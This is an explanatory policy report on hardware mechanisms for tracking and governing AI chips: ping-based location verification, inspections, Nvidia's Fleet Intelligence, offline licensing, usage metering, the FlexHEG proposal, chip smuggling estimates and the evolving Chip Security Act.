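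A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply cannot prove that it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, illustrates this with measured message times between data centres. In its example, a Japanese company buys a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, a message takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, which at the speed of light in fibre puts the chip within 933 km. IAPS concludes that it is not in China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. That is more than three times the real distance of about 1,360 km, so an investigator would learn only that the chip might be in China.

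The limit is so loose because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. On average, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

The result in the Tokyo case also depends on which speed the server uses. At the vacuum speed, 4.665 milliseconds would allow a distance of 1,400 km. That includes Shanghai, so the check would have failed to clear a chip that never left Japan. After trying the calculation on real ping times, IAPS expected such failures to be common at the vacuum speed, perhaps in more than half of cases. The fibre speed causes fewer failures, but someone could fool the check with a radio or laser link, which is faster than fibre. That would take a lot of effort, and the equipment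 at each end would add some delay. IAPS therefore suggests the vacuum speed as a fallback if such links become a serious concern.

### Why several landmarks help

Each reply defines a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. More landmarks also make it more likely that one is close to the chip. This matters more in practice because a short route leaves less room for detours and congestion. A landmark in Tokyo would probably have cleared the Japanese chip at either speed.

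Landmarks also need to be densest near the places a regulator wants to exclude. IAPS thought several would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from China, while parts of East Asia might need one for each large city. Seoul is roughly 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a chip in Seoul must reply much faster than one in Sydney to show it is outside China. Landmarks inside China would make the measurements more precise, but Chinese authorities could seize or tamper with them.

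The unsigned outline proposes that each landmark send about 20 pings in a row and keep the fastest, because congestion can only add to a ping's travel time. It also proposes comparing results over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

Some systems estimate where a device is instead of only limiting how far away it can be. They convert each delay into a likely distance, based on how fast traffic usually moves in that region. This produces a smaller area on the map but gives a dishonest owner more ways to fake the result. The owner can shift the estimate towards a false location by delaying replies to some landmarks and not others. In a 2010 study that IAPS cites, this method moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An owner could also make the chip look nearer than it is by renting a private fibre line that is faster than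 normal internet traffic.

Neither trick defeats a limit based on the speed of light in fibre. But the unsigned outline instead proposes a curve that about 95% of past measurements fall within, so roughly one measurement in twenty would exceed its "maximum" distance even if nobody cheated. For a regulator who only needs to know that a chip is not in China, the speed-of-light limit is safer, although it will leave more owners unable to prove this even when it is true.

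If the chip does the timing, for instance so that it can switch itself off in a forbidden country, an owner could put fake landmark servers in the same building. An engineer at the chip-security company Rambus describes this problem in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. To prevent this, the landmarks must also prove their identity to the chip.

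### Inspections, satellites and declarations

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the timing method with the alternatives on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The alternatives included physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

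Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October interview, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, said that all the other methods were too insecure and that some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Ping-based check** | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Works only while the chip is running and connected |
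| **Physical inspection** | The chips are in the building that day | Needs staff and access, and the chips can leave afterwards |
| **Video inspection** | The chips appear to be in the building | The owner can stage or fake the footage |
| **Satellite positioning** | A position to within 3 to 100 metres | Signals are easy to fake and hardly reach into data centres |
| **Owner's declaration** | Where the owner claims the chips are | Provides no independent evidence |

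Satellite positioning is precise and familiar, but it can be faked. A GPS receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, and anyone near it can broadcast stronger false ones. Researchers have done this with about $200 of equipment. Newer satellite signals carry a kind of signature that makes them harder to fake. Data centres would still need antennas to receive them, so satellite positioning might suit a few buildings close to a border better than chips in general.

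Internet addresses have a similar weakness, because an owner can route traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) and appear to be in another country. A VPN does not help the owner get around a timed check, since the detour only adds delay.

Relying on declarations is close to the present system. Tao Burga of the think tank Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that export control was "kind of an honor-based system" in which inspections rarely happen. A declaration at least gives an inspector something to check. Ping-based systems need declarations too, because a ping can show that a chip is within 900 km of Singapore but not whether it is supposed to be there.

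Physical inspection lets an inspector see and count the chips, and it could start at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes international inspectors who would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. But the owner's country has to let the inspectors in, and visits are expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends reserving visits for high-risk exports, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar considers video cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI.

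An inspection also goes out of date quickly. The smuggler in the CNAS paper sent the chips on to China after using them to fool inspectors. Daily pings would have shown that the chips had stopped responding, but not where they had gone. Chips in transit or in a warehouse do not respond either. Avellar identifies this as the method's blind spot, and many chips go missing at this stage.

### What CSET recommends, and what it would cost

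CSET prefers to combine the two methods, with a central ping-based system checking chips routinely and inspectors following up on suspicious results. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET proposes that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers.

CSET suggests first letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, rather than imposing this system immediately, so that industry can test the options. BIS could later make the best one compulsory or leave the choice open.

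To compare costs, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The ranking therefore does not seem to depend on a single assumption, though the simulation is only as good as its assumptions about how smugglers would respond. The amount of smuggling is also very uncertain. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

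CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than earlier estimates. In 2024 IAPS estimated that the system would need at most several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million in total to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting space on existing cloud servers could reduce this, and a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers.

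Both IAPS figures are small compared with the value of the chips, but the servers may not be the main expense. Neither figure includes the work of investigating false alarms. If a system checked 500,000 chips and wrongly flagged 1% of them in a year, somebody would have to investigate 5,000 false alarms.

CSET expects the checks to give investigators leads and to force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection. Feldgoise said that this would deter some smuggling but that nobody could know how much.

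The report also argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so the check cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. A company could move chips from an approved customer to an unapproved one across town without changing the result. Studies cited in the unsigned outline found even lower accuracy, locating devices to within 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

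A more basic limitation is that the check shows where a chip is, not who uses it. A Chinese company can rent computing time over the internet on chips in Malaysia, and those chips would pass the check because they never move. As smuggling becomes harder, more buyers may switch to renting, so a location check could work as designed and still do little to limit China's access to computing power.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

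Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already does part of this. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as software for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. The service combines operating data from the servers with the delay in communication to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, citing a Reuters story, reports that the delay is measured to Nvidia's own servers and gives only a rough location.

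Telemetry comes from software on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner might alter it. The delay is harder to fake, but it is useful only if Nvidia can be sure which chip responded. The service relies on attestation to identify the chip.

Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the older chips, since the demonstration on H100s also relied on a chip's signed identity. The limit matters because H100s were among the chips that traders sold openly in Shenzhen despite the export controls. Nvidia may have little evidence of where an older chip is beyond the owner's data and the speed of a reply, which another machine could have sent.

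The service covers more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count. Smugglers may have taken more than four times as many, 450,000, to China in two years. The chips covered belong to customers who agreed to install the software, which a smuggler is unlikely to do. Nvidia has since said it will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the service, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling when Reuters asked, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

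### If the key leaves the chip

Everything so far assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. With a stolen key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

How hard it is to extract the key is disputed. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key is very small and built into the chip, so removing it would take highly specialised tools. But Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks in a laboratory. Each chip has its own key, so extracting one would hide only one chip, and a smuggler with thousands would have to repeat the work or find a quick, cheap method. The check is therefore more reliable against ordinary smuggling rings than against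 a state.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip without a stored key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the small differences affect how fast their parts work. Their test makes the processing units inside a graphics processor (GPU) try to increase a shared counter at the same time. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

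The owner could record a single fingerprint and replay it from anywhere, so the test starts from a random number, called a seed, that changes which parts of the chip take part in the race and when. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the test with many seeds and store the results. Later, a server would send one of those seeds, compare the chip's answer with the stored one, and time the reply.

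Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the test on each one ten times with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two against the records of all 24 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time.

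That is a good result for a first attempt, but it comes from 24 chips, and a real registry would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip is shipped or restarted, or when it runs at a different temperature. The experiment showed that genuine chips can be told apart, but it did not test whether an attacker could imitate one in software.

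Timing is probably the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, whereas the location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. An owner who made the chip run the test 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. A signal in fibre can travel 2,900 km and back in that time, so a chip in Shenzhen could appear to answer from Singapore. Tee and Happel recognise that owners might speed up the test. A usable version would need to be much shorter or take almost exactly the same time on every run.

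## How could a chip license or report its own use?

A location check does not show what a chip is computing, and a smuggled chip keeps working after failing one. Offline licensing would make the chip stop unless someone kept approving its use. Usage records would show how much computing a chip had done and, with more effort, which code and data it had used. Both methods build on secret keys and signed firmware, which advanced AI chips already have, but they also need parts that nobody has yet tested in an AI accelerator against an owner determined to defeat them.

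### How offline licensing works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. A licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip then goes through these steps:

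1. At start-up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, which contains the regulator's public key.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks the signature, the chip ID and the licence number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
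5. At zero, the chip stops until it has another valid licence.

The signature stops owners from writing their own licences, the chip ID stops them from running a thousand chips on one licence, and the number stops them from using a licence twice. Owners can receive licences by email and carry them into a data centre that has no internet connection, which is why the licensing is called "offline".

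Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days.

A regulator concerned with the size of AI models might prefer to count operations, the individual additions and multiplications in a calculation. Suppose it licenses 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

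10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Each chip has its own meter, so each would receive a licence for 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the total. If the chips stood idle half the time, the licence would last 58 days. A budget of clock cycles would fall whenever the chips were switched on, even when idle. Petrie still prefers cycles, because every AI chip can count them and tampering with the count is harder.

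For comparison, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold would take a hundred of these licences and nearly eight years on 1,000 chips.

The regulator has to choose how long a licence should last. With short licences, a smuggled chip soon stops working, but honest owners have to renew constantly. Short licences could also use up the chip's memory. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses that nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and six-day licences would run out in 600 days. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie proposes that they prove by attestation that they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

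A regulator can stop a smuggled chip without reaching it, by no longer issuing licences for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that would be gentler on honest owners whose renewals are late. It would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. The 29-day job above would then take nearly eight years, which is too slow for training a large model, but the owner might still be able to recover some data.

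Some proponents want to use licensing for much more than export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "controllable pause button" that governments could use to halt the training of large models. That would work only if nearly all advanced chips needed licences, including those in the United States.

Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in its processors, through a programme called Intel On Demand. This shows that the basic technique works, but a smuggler whose AI chips have stopped working would have more reason to break it than Intel's customers do.

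Petrie estimated that developers could produce a trial version for AI chips in three months and a sturdier one in six. According to Nvidia's product documents, the H100 checks the signature on its firmware and refuses to load older versions, so it probably has the necessary security features. But the estimate was rough because Petrie had no access to the chip's private design. An update would do little about chips that smugglers already hold, because smugglers would not install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips, which would work on ordinary customers.

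### What usage records can prove

According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 accelerator already counts its operations, its memory use and the data that passes over its links. Nvidia built these counters for finding faults, and they are accessible through firmware, so a dishonest owner might alter them. A signature on a reading proves which chip produced it but not that the counter was accurate.

| Record | What it can show about a training run | What it leaves open |
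|---|---|---|
| **Operation count** | How much computing a chip did | Whether the work was training, and for which model |
| **Signed record of code and data** | Which program and data the chip loaded | What the owner's other chips were doing |
| **Record of links between chips** | How many chips could work together at high speed | What they computed |
| **Patterns of power and data traffic** | Whether the work resembled AI training | Whether the owner disguised it |

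The last method works well when chip owners don't try to evade it. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested such software on work that an owner has disguised.

Adding up operations across many chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a running total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each chip keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed and pass the whole list on with its results. A's 2,000 would already be on the list it gets back from B, so A would add only B's 1,000. Even with a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

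A developer could also stop a run just below a limit, save the half-trained model, and load it as "data" into a new run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne propose allowing large amounts of data onto the chip only after an auditor has confirmed the data's origin, or after a long wait. They calculate that if a chip stopped at 10²⁶ operations and the wait was three months, a run of 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. The wait would also delay honest researchers with new data, unless they let an auditor examine it.

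To help verify the code and data used in training, the chip could store a digital fingerprint of the model at random moments during training. The developer would later give an auditor the full copies of the model that match the fingerprints, along with the program and the data. The auditor could rerun short stretches of training to check that each copy leads to the next. This would be good evidence of how the developer made the model, but it would reveal the developer's secrets to the auditor.

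Another method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can sign a record of what it loads. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing such records in 2025. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could still run other software outside the sealed area. As of April 2025, Nvidia's trusted execution environment did not yet extend across several servers, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

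In principle, cryptographic proofs could replace trust in the hardware. Such a proof lets someone confirm that a computation was correct without repeating it or seeing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey, examines why these proofs require so much computation for AI and lists seven problems that researchers need to solve before the proofs become practical.

It is harder to prove that something did not happen. A developer who wants to show that it has not secretly trained a large model has to account for all its chips. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and signed records account for 6.9 million of them. At the speed used above, the remaining 300,000 hours allow about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. The developer could not have completed a secret training run of 10²⁴ operations in that month, but could have done so over three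 months with the same gap in each. This calculation assumes that the auditor knows about every chip the developer has, which location verification would help to establish.

Even a complete record of a chip's computations does not show the user's purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

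The amount of computing used is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Adapting an existing model to a new task typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in its original training, according to Ansari. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. A limit on operations is therefore better at catching a model's original training than at catching someone who later adapts the model to cause harm.

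### Limits on linked chips

A regulator could instead restrict how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips so that they can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. With an "adjustable cap", chips check one another's identities before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the number that may connect.

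The idea relies on a difference in how much data chips must exchange to train a model and to use one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text of questions and answers, which is very little data. But groups that train a model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's internal numbers. If a model has 100 billion of these numbers, at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. An H100's fastest links could move that in about 0.2 seconds. It would take 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, a limit that Ansari traces to a US government request for comments.

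Newer training methods weaken this limit because they exchange data much less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a training run whose groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so a 200-second wait would take up less than a tenth of the time. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

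O'Gara and colleagues add that an owner who tampered with a few chips could use them to connect groups, whereas under licensing the owner would have to tamper with every chip. Chips in large data centres also fail regularly, so a fixed group needs a secure way to add replacements.

Limits on the links between chips would probably require encrypting those links. Chip owners might want this encryption anyway, because it would make it harder to steal a model while it is running. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3% of its computing power.

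### The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee

The most ambitious proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British research funding agency, paid Petrie and colleagues to study it. FlexHEG would add a small "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator and put both in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor the data and instructions passing in and out, check them against a set of rules, and sign a certificate. A developer could use the certificate to prove, for example, that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing how the model works.

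A separate guarantee processor is easier to trust than the accelerator, whose design is complex and secret. The guarantee processor's designers could publish its plans, and inspectors could compare them with scans of randomly chosen chips. The developer's software would declare each operation the accelerator performs, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor would repeat a small random sample of these operations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest that about 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip would be enough.

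They think the best place for it is the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Data on its way to other servers has to pass through this controller, and companies other than Nvidia can make it. Amazon already installs its own. But the controller does not directly observe work inside the accelerator, and a skilled attacker might be able to feed it false readings from the chip's memory.

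If the device only reports how the chip is used, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because inspectors can later see that someone has opened it. If the device has to enforce limits on future use, the enclosure must detect a break-in and disable the accelerator immediately, for example by blowing fuses inside it. Otherwise the owner could remove the limits and keep using the accelerator.

The rules would also have to change as AI changes. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough authorised parties have signed it. Suppose five governments each hold a key and the device requires three signatures. Two governments could not then impose a rule alone, nor could a thief who stole two keys. Major changes could require more signatures than minor ones. An update could also change the list of signatories, so any three of the five might be able to remove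 the other two.

Owners might not install a rule they disliked. To prevent this, each operating licence could specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. With three-month licences, an owner could put off an update for up to three months.

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with FlexHEG, originally wanted devices that would enforce the agreed rules without reporting to anyone and would reject any update requiring them to report. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now consider this probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody should trust a new enclosure without occasional inspections, which require a list of each device's owner and location. Blocking certain updates would also require a layer of firmware that nobody could change, even to fix a mistake. Engineering cannot settle who should hold the keys, because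 that is a political question.

### What exists and what remains on paper

| Function | In products now sold | Prototypes and work in progress | On paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | Signed firmware; Intel's paid licences for extra functions | | An AI chip that stops or slows without a regulator's licence |
| **Metering** | Counters meant for engineers | A FlexHEG prototype that measures power use | Counters that resist a hostile owner |
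| **Records of code and data** | Attestation and sealed processing | Signed training records | Automatic, private checks across thousands of chips |
| **Limits on links** | Encryption between the H100 and its server's main processor | | Fixed sets and adjustable caps |
| **FlexHEG** | Programmable network controllers | The same power-measuring prototype | The full guarantee processor and enclosure |

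Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It puts on-chip metering, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licensing in the second-lowest category, for mechanisms that are plausible but still need research. It rates limits on links inside the chip as speculative, along with a requirement that several parties approve a training run. Software-based location checks rate higher, as "near-term". Ansari chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed and based the ratings on published work, so they would not reflect a secret project at a chip company.

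*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), another paper from the same month, similarly concludes that most hardware cannot yet support full governance by the chip itself, but that current hardware is good enough to protect a model from theft.

Published timelines range from under two years to about eight, partly because they measure different things. "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development" estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne expect deployment in two to four years if adding it is easy. If manufacturers have to build it into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that it will take 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replace older ones in advanced AI work. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the replacement would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

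Ansari cites a similar range for metering, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

These estimates are for what an organised effort could achieve, counted from when somebody funds the work. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Ansari's ratings suggest that it will miss the 2027 target. Every accelerator sold before it is ready adds to the stock of chips without it.

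### When the owner is the attacker

An owner who wants to defeat a licence or a meter has the chip in their building and can study it for months. They might try to extract the chip's key, as with location checks. They might also look for a firmware bug, interfere with the meter, or disturb the chip electrically as it checks a signature. Someone could also steal the regulator's signing key or tamper with the chips before they leave the factory.

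A tamper-resistant enclosure is difficult to build around an AI chip. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Technicians also need to replace failed parts, and each repair is an opportunity to tamper. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices, from two suppliers, with the highest rating under the main US standard for cryptographic hardware. They think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available, though nobody knows what that would cost per chip.

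Proponents answer that the protection does not have to be perfect. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork will mostly try software tricks, which signed firmware can largely prevent. Well-funded criminals may attack some chips physically, so the aim is to make this cost more than following the rules. States can open any single chip, but opening thousands would be too expensive and would leave evidence. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals that show when someone has broken them.

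The argument from cost is convincing for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but much weaker for a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key, which could unlock every chip of the same model at once. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key would still be a single point of failure unless updates also needed several signatures. Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone inspects the chip. That could work under a treaty whose members accept inspections, but American inspectors won't be able to examine accelerators smuggled into Shenzhen.

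*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, until research makes substantial progress, violators could probably get around both security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to them. It recommends combining both with whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. States could start using those methods much sooner because they need little or no new technology. Their success, however, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

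## Who wants location checks made compulsory, and how far have they got?

Location checks are closer to becoming law than any other control on AI chips. The Chip Security Act passed its House committee in March 2026 with no votes against it, and by November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. But its sponsors have loosened it so much since 2025 that an exporter might now be able to comply without putting anything in a chip.

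### How much smuggling there is

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. So even the main seller accepts that smuggling happens, though its scale is much harder to establish.

The Justice Department has investigated alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Vietnam Star. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China.

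| Figure | What it counts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| **2,400 chips** | One order through a shell company in Malaysia | A single case, which CNAS describes in detail |
| **Over $160 million** | Chips that alleged smuggling rings moved to China | Allegations under investigation in 2025 |
| **Over 450,000 chips** | All smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025 | One outside estimate |
| **$12 billion** | Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed | A press figure for sales, not for smuggling |

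The best-documented cases are also the smallest. If a chip costs $30,000, $160 million buys about 5,300, and the estimate of 450,000 is more than eighty times that. Some gap is normal because investigators never find all the smuggling, but these cases do little to confirm the estimate. At the same price, Megaspeed's $12 billion would buy up to 400,000 chips, so any estimate of the total could change a great deal depending on where its chips went.

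The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants stricter controls, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips. According to Asianet Newsable, this report helped prompt the Chip Security Act. Finding such chips at a Chinese company does not prove they were smuggled, because Nvidia could legally sell some advanced models in China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023.

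Opponents can fairly object that the benefit of a mandate is too uncertain to weigh against its cost. Supporters can reply that the figures are poor because officials cannot see where exported chips are, and that location checks would help them find out.

### The bill as introduced

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025 and led it there with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

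The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) opens by suggesting that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to friendly countries. This part is a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force.

The main clause gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip, or computer containing one, in certain export-control categories before it went abroad. The clause also applied to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so it would have covered later sales of the same chip. It did not apply to chips that were already abroad and stayed where they were.

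Another clause would have required anyone with an export licence to promptly tell BIS, the department's export-control bureau, about "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The clause did not require licence holders to look for such information.

Besides requiring chips to report their location, the first version of the bill would have required Commerce to study stronger mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce judged any of them appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which fears that the bill would make chips less secure, took "modify the functionality" to mean slowing a chip down or fitting a kill switch. That reading is reasonable, though the text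 never used the term "kill switch", and it means the bill gave Commerce a route to disabling chips later.

The remaining clauses would have let Commerce itself check who owned exported chips and where they were, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. Commerce would also have reported to Congress every year on new mechanisms and on whether chips that had them could go to more countries.

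### How audits came to qualify

Most of the loosening happened within two months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text dated 15 July 2025, doubled the main deadline to a year and dropped the study of workload checks and of altering illegal chips. Chips also no longer had to be "outfitted with" a security mechanism, only "secured by" one, which could be a periodic audit of the building they were in.

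The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text at length and compares it with the original, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. Huizenga offered a later version on 28 June as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

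| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as a mechanism** | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security that verifies location | Audits, company declarations, pings, or another method that Commerce accepts | The same choices |
| **Deadline for the first mechanisms** | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report to Congress at 210 days |
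| **Reports of diversion or tampering** | Licence holders must report, within 180 days | Commerce must write a reporting duty into its rule, within one year | Commerce may include a reporting duty |
| **Stronger mechanisms** | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them | The same |
| **Kill switches** | No clause against them | Very probably the same clause as in June | Congress does not direct Commerce to require them |

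The company declarations are available only for chips that are accounted for by an American company, its subsidiary or, in the June version, another entity that Commerce considers reliable. The bill calls them "attestations", although the company makes them, not the chip. An American company would also have to show that it continuously controls, operates, repairs and disposes of the chips. That would suit the big American cloud companies, which run their own data centres abroad.

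Commerce decides which mechanism applies, and the June amendment lets it set different rules for different regions and companies. It could require pings in Malaysia and accept a declaration from an American company in Germany. But it could also accept audits everywhere, in which case the Act would require inspections without putting any control in the chip.

Rehman's main complaint is that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out before they arrive, so Rehman wants visits at random or on very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This is a good objection, because the smuggler in Malaysia fooled inspectors with a temporary installation. Commerce could order surprise visits under the text, but it doesn't have to.

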